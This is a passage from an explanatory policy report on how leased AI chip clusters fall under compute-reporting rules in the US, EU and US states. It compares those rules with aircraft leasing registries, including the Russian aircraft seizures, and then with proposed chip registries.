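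The clause on clusters does not use the word "own". In the same section, the drafters asked developers about "the ownership and possession of the model weights", so they did distinguish between the two for software. For hardware they used "acquire", which fits a buyer, and "possess", which fits whoever has the machines.

The order also required the department to propose a rule under which US cloud providers would report any foreign customer that used their service to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Providers would also have had to pass on similar reports from foreign resellers. This duty depended on the service contract, so it would have applied equally to a provider that leased its chips.

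### The Commerce Department's proposal

BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of a computing cluster" above the same 10²⁰ threshold. BIS raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Several linked buildings could then form one cluster, even if they had different site hosts.

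Companies would have sent BIS a notice every quarter, covering their plans for the next six months. SpaceX's leased Vera Rubin chips, for example, are due in the first half of 2027. Under the proposed timetable, SpaceX would have had to include them in its notice of 15 January 2027, if not earlier. BIS would then have sent questions, and SpaceX would have had 30 days to answer.

Those questions would have suited a developer much better than a lessor. An SPV would have had nothing to contribute on most of the topics BIS listed, which were training activities, the protection of model weights, the results of safety tests and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not mention a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required reports of both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was open-ended.

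BIS probably did not have SPVs in mind. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. In January 2024, it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. When BIS announced the proposal, it justified the reports by the need for AI that is safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. These qualities depend more on the model than on who paid for the chips.

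Industry groups objected mainly to the workload. BIS expected the new reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The trade association CCIA (2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked that companies report only once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted BIS to clarify whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

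That question matters more for leased hardware. "Possess" in the order describes a continuing state, while "coming into possession" in the proposal describes an event. The proposal's introduction mentions updates and changes to earlier reports, but the text of the rule does not require a separate notice when a company gives up a cluster. After a five-year lease ended, someone reading the lessee's last report could have thought the lessee still had the machines.

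### Who would have reported a leased cluster?

The proposal defined "knowledge" and "company" but not "acquire" or "possession". The table applies the ordinary meanings of the undefined words to a cluster that an SPV buys and leases to an AI company. The AI company hires a contractor to run the machines in another firm's building and sells some of the capacity to a cloud customer.

| Party | Argument for reporting | Argument against | Likely result |
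|---|---|---|---|
| SPV (lessor) | It acquires title to the machines | It never has them in its hands | Probably reports |
| AI company (lessee) | It has possession under the lease, and may have designed the cluster | It did not buy the machines, and a contractor holds them | Reports |
| Contractor (operator) | It has physical custody, and may have built the cluster | It holds the machines on the lessee's behalf | Unclear |
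| Site host | The machines are in its building | It only supplies space, power and cooling | Probably does not report |
| Cloud customer | It may have a whole cluster to itself | It has access to a service, not possession | Does not report the cluster, but reports any training run above 10²⁶ operations |

The lessee's position is the clearest. Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code defines a lease as a transfer of "the right to possession and use of goods", so a company that takes delivery of leased hardware possesses it in the ordinary legal sense. If US courts treated the lease as a disguised loan, as they might with SpaceX's lease, the lessee would also count as the buyer.

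So the SPV, the lessee and perhaps the contractor could all have reported the same machines. BIS could have spotted the duplicates by comparing where the machines were, if it had asked for that information. Some duplication might have helped, because BIS could have checked the lessee's figures against the lessor's records.

A cluster might also have gone unreported. The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which for companies meant those organised under US law. If an Irish SPV leased a cluster in Texas directly to a French AI company, neither would have been covered, even though the machines were in the US. The only US companies involved might have been the contractor and the site host, and each could have argued that the cluster was in someone else's possession. A US subsidiary on either side of the lease would have closed this gap, and a foreign company running a large Texas site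 would usually have one.

Large clusters can also go unreported when their ownership is split. If three SPVs each lease 30,000 H100s to one company, and it links the chips into a single cluster, the cluster exceeds the threshold on the 8-bit count, but no SPV has acquired enough chips to have to report. Only a rule that includes the lessee would require the cluster to be reported. Such a cluster is plausible because SpaceX already leases chips from more than one lessor.

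Law firms' summaries of the proposal differ on who would have to report. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* says that it would bind "developers and owners" of models and clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* refers to AI developers and "hardware providers", while Locke Lord's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* refers to developers and "cloud computing providers". These are opening summaries for clients rather than considered opinions on leases, but an SPV would expect to report after reading only Baker Botts' summary and not after reading only Locke Lord's.

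### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS has never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as proposed but not enacted.

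The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on for its proposal. The act lets the president demand information to study US industry's ability to support national defence. A later administration could use the same power as long as Congress keeps the act in force, but it would have to decide what "possession" means, since more of the largest clusters now belong to a lessor.

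### Laws that count training compute

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a model, rather than whoever possesses the hardware. A provider is a body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks.

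California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ training operations, and the strictest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered "a person that has trained at least one frontier model". Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

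Under all three laws, chip ownership makes no difference. If Anthropic trains one model partly on TPUs that it leases from an SPV and partly on Nvidia chips that it rents from SpaceX, it has to add together the operations from both. The SPV and SpaceX have no duty for that model, because neither trained it.

A developer can reach these thresholds on a cluster too small for the 2023 order. For example, a start-up might rent 20,000 H100s and run them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

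- 20,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 40% = 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
- At that rate, the start-up passes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after about 15 days.
- It passes California's 10²⁶ threshold after about 146 days.

These rules therefore help a government learn who is making powerful models, but they are much less useful for finding hardware. None of the three laws requires a developer to list its data centres, and a company that uses a million chips only to serve existing models does not add to its training total. A cluster report can also come months before training starts, when a government still has time to ask questions.

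The developer also counts the operations its own model used. An outsider who suspected that the total exceeded 10²⁶ would want the cluster operator's records of how many chips ran and for how long. This is a good argument for requiring reports on both models and clusters, although the operator may not know which jobs belonged to one model.

### How the EU counts data centres

The EU also has a reporting scheme for data centre buildings, which tracks energy and water use rather than AI. The underlying directive refers to the "owners and operators" of data centres, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) makes the operator alone responsible for reporting. Each year the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must send its figures to a European database. The Indiana site where Anthropic will use leased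 TPUs is 430 megawatts, or 860 times that size.

Each report must name both the owner and the operator of the data centre. This separates ownership from operation more clearly than the US proposal did, but apparently only for the site, because the regulation does not require reports to name the owner of the servers. If Hyperion were in Europe, its report would presumably name Laidley as the owner and Meta as the operator. Reports on Anthropic's TPU sites would name the project companies that own the buildings, but not the SPV that owns a million chips inside them.

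How much the operator knows about the equipment depends on the type of site. In an "enterprise" data centre, one company runs everything for its own needs. In a "co-hosting" data centre, the operator supplies the servers and customers run their software on them, as at Colossus. In a "colocation" data centre, customers install and manage their own servers, while the operator sells them space, power, cooling and security.

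The colocation operator has to report on machines that belong to other people. It can measure their electricity use at the power supply, so the site's total should be reliable whoever owns the equipment. Server and storage capacity are harder to report, because only the tenants know exactly what they have installed. Before the scheme began, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to clarify what information colocation and co-hosting operators would be able to disclose.

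The regulation gives these operators two concessions. They may collect figures from tenants through an anonymous internal system, so their reports need not name the tenants. For the first two reporting periods, an operator that could not gather enough data on server and storage capacity could report on part of the site and estimate the share of floor area covered. In March 2026 a draft amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), removed the time limit on the second concession.

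Leased equipment does not fit the definitions well. A colocation customer is someone who "owns and manages" the equipment, but when servers are leased, the lessor owns them and the lessee manages them. Read literally, neither is a customer. This probably has little practical effect, because the duty to report falls on the site's operator, who would ask whoever runs the machines. The wording does suggest that the drafters assumed tenants would buy their own servers.

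The database would be a poor tool for compute accounting even if every tenant cooperated. It bases server capacity on a server performance test, and one permitted shortcut is to look up the model of the central processor, which does little of the computing in an AI cluster. Installed power could be more useful to an analyst. Each data centre files one set of figures, which limits double counting, but the power figure does not show which chips the centre uses.

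Outsiders see much less, because the database publishes totals for each country and for the EU but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. DCNews' *UE pune presiune pe giganții tehnologici să se alinieze politicilor ecologiste*, drawing on Politico, reports that the Commission found only 36% of sites in the EU disclose the required data. Low compliance probably distorts the totals more than any confusion over leases.

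A public label will reveal a little more. The European Commission published the final rules for it on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, and anyone will be able to look them up. Under the European Commission's draft annexes (2026), the label would give the site's name, type, location and operator. It would leave out the owner's name, which is in the same database entry as the operator's, and the names of the site's tenants.

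The European Parliament and the member states' governments were still examining the rules in November. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess* reports that on 10 November Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish member of the Parliament, called for each site's consumption to be published. These figures would help analysts estimate the size of individual clusters from their electricity use.

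### Proposals of 2026

US proposals have mostly continued to focus on developers. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review in which companies give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, whether the review covers a model depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, so coverage doesn't depend on training compute or cluster size. Lessors have no role in the review.

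Two legislative proposals that the service describes also concern models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a July discussion draft, would set rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models. Neither description includes a duty to report clusters, so an SPV would probably have no obligations under either.

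Governments elsewhere are paying more attention to the hardware and the buildings. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports, but under a lease the importer may be the lessor, the operator or the supplier, so Malaysia will need to specify who files. The European Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum standards for data centres' energy and water use, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. The standards would add obligations for new and refurbished sites, but do not appear to give any role to a company that owns only the chips.

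### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | What a lease changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110, section 4.2 | Cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses it | Lessor and lessee might both report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS proposal, September 2024 | Cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or a training run above 10²⁶ operations | US persons who acquire, develop or come into possession of the cluster, or train the model | The same; foreign lessors and lessees are not covered | Never finalised |
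| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model's provider | Nothing | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, on safety rather than chips | Nothing | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, on safety rather than chips | Nothing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
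| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | Data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | The data centre's operator | The report does not name the chips' owner | In force; label rules under scrutiny in November |
| US Order 14409 | Model with advanced cyber capabilities | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier model | Probably the developer | Probably nothing | Discussion draft in July |
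| Malaysian disclosure plan | GPU imports | Data centres | The importer may be the lessor, the operator or the supplier | Planned |

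## Leased aircraft: a registry that separates owner from operator

None of the rules on large clusters provides for separate records of who owns the chips and who runs them. Aviation has long separated the two because airlines lease many of the aircraft they fly. (SpaceX's hell-or-high-water lease follows the pattern of an aircraft lease.) A national register gives each aircraft a nationality and makes one state responsible for its safety, while an international registry records financial claims on it. Russia severely tested this arrangement in March 2022 by keeping about 400 aircraft that foreign lessors wanted back.

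### A nationality for every aircraft

The basic rules come from the Chicago Convention of 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, reprints it with later amendments in *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Under the convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and it may be registered in only one state at a time. Wherever the aircraft flies, that state must make sure it complies with the rules of the air, certify that it is fit to fly, and license its radio and crew.

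An aircraft's nationality need not match its owner's. Each state decides which aircraft to register, and Bermuda, a British territory, has registered aircraft that Irish companies own and Russian airlines fly. But Bermuda's inspectors are thousands of miles from those airlines' crews and workshops. This problem has grown. ICAO's *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017) notes that airlines had increasingly used foreign-registered aircraft over the previous three decades.

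### How Article 83 bis moves safety duties

Article 83 bis, an amendment in force since 1997, lets the state of registry hand some of its duties to the state where the airline has its principal place of business. It works in four steps:

1. An airline leases an aircraft that is on another state's register.
2. The two states agree which of the four duties will move. They can transfer all of them or only some.
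3. The state of registry stops being responsible for the duties it has transferred.
4. Other states must accept the transfer once ICAO has registered and published the agreement, or once one of the two states has notified them directly.

The last step, publication, matters at foreign airports because an inspector in Turkey who finds a Russian crew licence on a Bermuda-registered aircraft needs to know that Russia was entitled to issue it. Publication has been slow to modernise. ICAO's *Safety aspects of economic liberalization and Article 83 bis* describes an online system for these agreements as still in preparation after March 2018.

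Suppose an Irish lessor owns an airliner on Bermuda's register and leases it to a Russian airline. Bermuda and Russia signed an Article 83 bis agreement in September 1999. The English judgment *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025) summarises the agreement, and the table shows the agreement's effect.

| Duty | Without an agreement | Under the 1999 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules of the air | Bermuda | Russia |
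| License the crew | Bermuda | Russia |
| Supervise flight operations | Bermuda | Russia |
| Certify airworthiness | Bermuda | Bermuda |
| License the radio | Bermuda | Apparently Bermuda |

Neither the Irish owner nor Ireland has any of these duties. The owner can require good maintenance in the lease, but the treaty places the duties on the states that can supervise the aircraft and its crew. Because the treaty lists the duties and assigns each one, they can be applied without deciding who "controls" the aircraft.

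The transfer does not change the aircraft's nationality. Some insurers argued that the agreements had "effectively" made Russia the country of registry, which would have limited one lessor's claim to $300 million. Butcher called this argument surprising and rejected it, because an aircraft can have only one country of registry.

### The registry of financial claims

The Cape Town Convention created the International Registry to show who would be paid first if an airline failed, which national registers do not reliably show. The convention's rules for aircraft are in the *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001), usually called the Aircraft Protocol, which has been in force since March 2006. Eighty-two states and the European Union have joined it, according to *The Aircraft Protocol to the Cape Town Convention* (Goode, 2024).

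A lessor or lender registers its interest against a particular aircraft or engine. If the airline later pledges the same aircraft to a bank, the bank's claim generally ranks behind the registered one. A buyer who registers the sale takes the aircraft free of any unregistered interest, even one the buyer knew about, so lessors have a strong reason to register. The convention covers both leases and secured loans, and national law decides which of the two a contract is. A financier can therefore protect itself without first settling whether its contract is a lease or a secured loan, a question that remains open for SpaceX's chip lease.

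The Aircraft Protocol identifies an object by the manufacturer's name, the model and the serial number. It covers airframes only if they can carry at least eight people or more than 2,750 kilograms of goods, and jet engines only if they produce at least 1,750 pounds of thrust. Engines have their own entries because airlines often swap them between aircraft. Fitting a leased engine to someone else's aircraft does not change who owns the engine.

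### How a lessor takes an aircraft back

As long as the airline keeps to the lease, the protocol entitles it to "quiet possession and use" of the aircraft. After a default, the lessor needs both possession of the aircraft and its removal from the old register, because it cannot register the aircraft in a new country while the old registration stands. An airline in dispute with its lessor may refuse to request the removal.

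The lessor therefore obtains the request in advance. At the start of the lease, the airline signs an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorisation and files it with the authority that keeps the register. Only the party named in the document can then use it, and the airline cannot withdraw it without that party's written consent. If the lessor becomes entitled to act, the authority must remove the aircraft from the register and help to export it, subject to safety law. Holders of higher-ranking registered claims must first agree or be paid. Countries that accept the relevant articles give their authorities five working days to do this.

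The protocol also offers countries a stricter rule for insolvency. Under this option, the airline must hand over the aircraft after a fixed waiting period unless it has made good its defaults and promised to perform the rest of the lease. Chip lessors have no comparable treaty.

Recovering a leased aircraft can still take years, as Mondaq's *Termination, Recovery & Damages* shows. The Vietnamese airline VietJet missed rent on four Airbus aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the financiers terminated the leases in 2021. Japanese special purpose companies owned the aircraft and leased them to VietJet's own special purpose companies, which subleased them to the airline. VietJet asked the English court for relief, arguing partly that the deal was a financing and gave it options to buy, but the court upheld the termination. The claimant, FW Aviation, got possession in December 2022, yet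 the aircraft left Vietnam only between June 2024 and March 2025. Three of the four came back in poor condition, according to Solicitors Journal's *Commercial Court rules on aircraft leasing indemnities in FW Aviation v VietJet*.

### Owners in name

The registered owner of an aircraft may hold title on someone else's behalf. The US register is open mainly to American citizens and companies, so a foreign investor who wants a US registration can transfer title to an American trustee, usually a bank or trust company. The trustee appears as the owner and the investor keeps the economic benefit, so a bank can be the registered owner of many aircraft that it did not pay for and does not fly. The Aircraft Protocol allows for such trusts by letting a person register an interest "in an agency, trust or other representative capacity".

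An ordinary subsidiary can hide its ultimate owner just as well. EasyJet leased six aircraft from an Irish company that belonged, through another Irish company, to Russia's state transport lessor. When the European Union imposed sanctions in 2022, the Irish lessor's name alone would not have shown whether they applied. EasyJet ended the leases and left the aircraft in Madrid and Cyprus, saying it could no longer maintain them. The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026) reports that the Irish company's liquidators are suing for at least $72 million and argue that the sanctions did not apply, partly because the lessor was Irish. EasyJet intends to defend the claim in full.

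### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing 515 aircraft worth about $10 billion from foreign companies, according to Russian press figures in Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026). Of these, 407 stayed in Russia.

Counts of the leased aircraft disagree, even with two kinds of registry. A Russian government programme put the number of passenger aircraft leased from foreign lessors at about 700 in April 2022, and the transport minister spoke of moving almost 800 aircraft to the Russian register. The definitions probably differ. The figure of 515 covers Boeing, Airbus and Embraer models, according to UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*, and some aircraft on foreign registers had Russian owners.

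Western sanctions forced lessors to end their leases within weeks, and most demanded their aircraft back within days. Butcher recounts Russia's response. On 10 March it banned the export of aircraft. On 12 March Bermuda announced that it had suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft operating in Russia. Two days later Russia passed a law that let its aviation authority issue certificates instead. On 15 March Russia suspended the agreement with Bermuda. From 23 March an airline could put a leased aircraft on the Russian register without the lessor's consent or proof that the foreign register had removed it. The same aircraft could then be on two registers, which the Chicago Convention forbids.

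The lessors' best chance came when an aircraft flew abroad. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, tracked its aircraft, terminated the leases, obtained letters confirming that the airworthiness certificates were suspended, and asked local authorities to ground the aircraft. It recovered 18 aircraft, most of them already outside Russia at the time of the invasion, from a group of airlines with strong Turkish connections. With one exception, AerCap got nothing back unless the airline cooperated. One airline told AerCap that it would fly an aircraft to Egypt and declare a technical fault there so AerCap could have it seized. AerCap still got the aircraft only after a meeting with Egypt's aviation minister that October.

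A court order was not always enough to keep an aircraft grounded. In June 2022 a court in Sri Lanka ordered the arrest of an Aeroflot aircraft at AerCap's request. The authorities released it four days later, after Russia threatened to end an arrangement for oil and gas exports.

Operating an aircraft did not give an airline final control over it either. The cargo airline AirBridgeCargo could not use its Western aircraft profitably within Russia and applied to export its whole fleet. Three of those aircraft belonged to Irish leasing companies whose ultimate owner was also the airline's main shareholder, but even they stayed in Russia.

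| Power | Ordinary aircraft lease | Aircraft kept in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the use | Airline | Airline, within government limits |
| Enter and administer | Airline; the lessor can usually inspect | Airline; lessors' consultants tried to inspect some aircraft |
| Switch off (ground) | Airline, or the state that certifies airworthiness | Airline or the Russian authorities; Bermuda's suspension did not stop domestic flights |
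| Move | Airline, within the lease terms | Airline, but only with permission to export |
| Sell | Lessor, subject to the lease | Lessor, in practice mainly to the Russian side |
| Take back | Lessor, after a default or at the end of the term | Russian government decides |

Many lessors eventually settled. The Russian insurer AlfaStrakhovanie counts 145 aircraft settled in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026). That leaves about 200 in dispute. Russia's transport ministry plans to extend the special regime to the end of 2028.

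### Can an owner lose what it still owns?

Lessors also claimed on their own insurance. Six claims, covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for over $4.5 billion, went to trial together in London, according to the High Court's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). One lessor settled during the trial. The lessors still held title, and the aircraft were mostly undamaged. The war-risk insurers argued that this was not a loss, since an owner could still exercise some of its rights, such as selling the aircraft.

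Butcher disagreed in his judgment of June 2025. He applied the test of whether the lessors had, more likely than not, been permanently deprived of possession, and found that they had been from 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect. Their later sale of title did not disprove this, because they had already lost possession.

He then had to decide who had caused the loss. The "all risks" insurers would pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the "war risks" insurers would pay if the government had kept them. There was some evidence that the airlines were responsible, because one of them, Smartavia, had strong reasons to keep its fleet and cooperated very little with AerCap. But even Smartavia had waited for the government's instructions, several other airlines wanted to return some aircraft, and no airline could return any without permission after the ban.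 The judge therefore held the war risks insurers liable.

AerCap won $1.035 billion and more than $240 million in interest, according to *Russian aircraft policy claims update on appeal and costs* by its lawyers, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It had sought roughly $2 billion under the all-risks cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It had also received $1.3 billion from settlements in Russia. The result is not final, because in March 2026 the Court of Appeal let the war risks insurers challenge several findings, including that the aircraft were lost, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026). A separate trial, on insurance that the airlines had arranged, was due to begin in October, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

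### What carries over to chips

The division of duties in Article 83 bis would suit chips well, because a government could give one duty to the operator and another to the lessor without deciding which of them is in control. The rule on engines would also work for chips. Operators replace failed accelerators much as airlines swap engines, and a leased chip should not change owners when someone installs it in another firm's server.

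The number of chips is a bigger obstacle. The 515 aircraft were worth an average of about $19 million each, while the million or so TPUs that Anthropic will lease cost about $35,000 each, including the equipment around them. A registry that listed every chip separately would need about 550 entries to cover the value of one such aircraft. Registering racks or whole clusters would reduce the number of entries but would not show when someone replaced a chip inside.

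Chips and servers have serial numbers too, but outsiders can't easily check them. An aircraft displays its registration mark on the outside, and AerCap could follow its fleet by tracking flights. To read a chip's serial number, an inspector has to enter the data centre or rely on software that the operator runs.

An airliner is easier to move than a cluster because it needs only a crew, fuel and permission to fly. But AerCap's chances to recover aircraft came from international flights. A cluster's operator can serve customers around the world from one building, and so earn money abroad without exposing the hardware to seizure there. Chips also don't need an airworthiness certificate that a foreign authority can suspend.

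Remote use also complicates the division of responsibility between states. Article 83 bis involves the state of registry and the state of the airline, whose crew is on board. A chip's lessor, site, operator and user could be in four different countries, and the user's country might have no way to inspect the machine.

Delay would cost a chip lessor more than an aircraft lessor. VietJet's aircraft took 18 to 27 months to leave Vietnam after the claimant got possession. If chips last six years, that would be between a quarter and three-eighths of a chip's life.

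The Russian losses are not very relevant to SpaceX's lease, because the planned sites and their operator are American. They are more relevant to foreign-owned chips in countries such as Malaysia or Thailand. If the host government banned export of the chips, the lessor would keep its title but might have to rely on insurance to recover their value.

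## Proposals for a registry of AI chips

AI chips have no equivalent of aviation's two registers. Researchers have proposed a single register since at least 2023, and most of their designs start with the owner, because companies that ran large clusters at the time usually bought their own chips. Under a lease, the owner may be an SPV that cannot find a chip, stop it or tell what it is computing.

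### From a directory of owners to location checks

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check whether anyone had broken an agreed rule on training large models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, so they would need a complete list to sample from. Governments would follow each chip from the factory to its final buyer and enter the buyer's name and the chip's unique ID in a "chip owner directory". The directory would have to be updated when a chip was resold or damaged.

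Shavit thought a registry would be manageable because data-centre operators bought most of the chips and could easily report transfers. Leasing weakens that assumption. Inspectors would also ask for training records showing what each sampled chip had been doing. An SPV doesn't have these records, because they belong to the lessee, or to the lessee's customer if the chips have been rented out again.

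The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, suggested a smaller scheme the same year in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). BIS would keep a register of exported chips, draw a random set of IDs every two weeks, and give the owners short notice to present those chips. The cheapest method was to have owners mail the chips to a US government office.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If smugglers have taken 10,000 out of 1 million chips, each inspection has a 99% chance of checking a chip that is still in place. The chance that 229 inspections all miss the smuggled chips is 0.99²²⁹, or about 10%. BIS would have about a 90% chance of detecting smuggling on that scale, and repeating the sample every six months would take about 460 inspections a year.

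CNAS considered owners who lack physical access to their chips, and would make them responsible for coordinating with the firm that has it. For a leased chip, the SPV would receive the notice and the operator would have to remove the chip. If the operator refused, BIS might investigate the SPV. A new lease could require the operator to cooperate, but existing leases may not include that requirement.

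A later paper, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It recommended that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. This list fits leases badly, because a sale of title from one fund to another would require a notice even if nothing changed at the site, while a new lessee in the same country would not. By contrast, a new user can trigger the export rule of November 2026, but a new owner normally does not.

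*Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* called blanket registration one of the US government's most likely next steps against smuggling, but Congress has instead moved towards checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad, through site inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's version from March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version refers to audits at "the end-user's approved destination", wording that fits a lessee better than an SPV.

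Although the bill does not explicitly create a registry, someone will have to keep a list of chips and their approved destinations to tell whether a chip is in the wrong place.

### Registries for an international agreement

Other researchers have designed registries for a treaty that limits AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that "AI chip owners / data center operators" register the chips they own and the chips' locations with a central regulator. A sale would require updating the registry with the new owner and location.

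The slash in that phrase implies that the owner and the operator are the same party. Under a lease, the operator owns none of the chips, so on a literal reading only the SPV would have to register. Scher and Thiergart use "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for a site and leave the institutional details aside. That is reasonable in a study of what governments could verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without knowing who owns them, but a law would have to be more precise about who is responsible.

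Scher and Thiergart also suggest a register of data centres, including those that have no AI chips but could install them later. A possible threshold is 1 megawatt of power consumption, enough to run about 1,000 H100s. Thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands, would qualify. Leasing affects this register less, because the building stays where it is when the chips inside change owners or lessees.

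They rate both registers as highly feasible in under a year, assuming governments badly want an agreement. They acknowledge that getting started would be hard because millions of chips are already in use and there is no central record of them.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to pause the training of very large models. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, and a central database would record its serial number, past owners, location, declared use and any transfer "across organizations or borders". This proposal comes closer to covering leases, because delivery to a lessee moves a chip from one organisation to another and so should count as a transfer. A separate scheme would require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider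 the database feasible, especially if combined with audits of data centres, but warn that it could become symbolic without credible checks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. It rates a chip registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart give a broadly similar rating. The database itself is the easy part of a registry, and neither rating depends on who must keep the entries up to date.

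| Proposal | Who would register a leased chip | What the record would hold | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The owner, so the SPV | Chip ID and owner | Lessee, creditor, site host, operator, user |
| CNAS, 2023 | The SPV, with the operator's help | Chip ID, owner and intended location | Lessee, creditor, operator, user |
| Scher and Thiergart | The SPV or the operator | Owner and location; data centres separately | Lessee, creditor, user |
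| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The manufacturer first; later filers unclear | Past owners, transfers, location, declared use | Creditor; users are in a separate scheme |
| CNAS, 2025 | Whoever exports the chip or transfers ownership | Exports, re-exports, new owners | Lessee, creditor, operator, user |

None of the proposals would require registrants to name the creditor, although a lender may decide where a chip goes after a default. None has a separate field for each of the lessor, site host, operator and user.

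### What existing records already hold

In the United States, a lender with a security interest in equipment usually files a public notice called a financing statement. SpaceX's lessor would need to file one too if its lease is really a loan. Under section 9-502 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statement must name the debtor and the creditor and indicate the collateral, for which the words "all assets" are enough. It does not have to list the machines' serial numbers, give their address or describe their use.

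The place of filing doesn't show where the hardware is either. A creditor generally files in the state where the debtor is organised, so the notice for a rack in Tennessee may be in Delaware. Some notices are also out of date, because a lender whose business loan has been repaid usually doesn't have to withdraw its notice unless the borrower asks. A notice normally lapses after five years unless the creditor renews it, and some of SpaceX's batch leases will run for five years and three months.

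For a leased rack, the lender may file against the SPV, and the SPV may file against the lessee as a precaution. Anyone who found both filings could connect the lender, SPV and lessee, which is more than the proposed registries would allow. But neither filing would reliably identify the rack, its operator or its user.

Company accounts mostly give sums of money. SpaceX discloses what its subsidiary owes Valor but not which machines the debt paid for, and a private SPV usually publishes no accounts. The manufacturer presumably knows the serial number and first buyer of every chip, but what it knows after that depends on what customers tell it when they need repairs or software.

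### One rack from purchase to resale

The following example traces a rack of 72 GPUs that an SPV buys in 2027 with borrowed money and sells in 2030.

| Event | Owner | Operator | Location | User | Owner-only register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV buys the rack | SPV | None yet | In transit | None yet | New entry |
| AI company leases it | SPV | AI company's contractor | First data centre | AI company | No change |
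| AI company rents it to a start-up | SPV | Contractor | First data centre | Start-up | No change |
| AI company stops paying the SPV | SPV | Contractor | First data centre | Start-up | No change |
| SPV repossesses the rack | SPV | None | Warehouse | None | No change |
| SPV sells it to a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Second data centre | Its customers | New entry |

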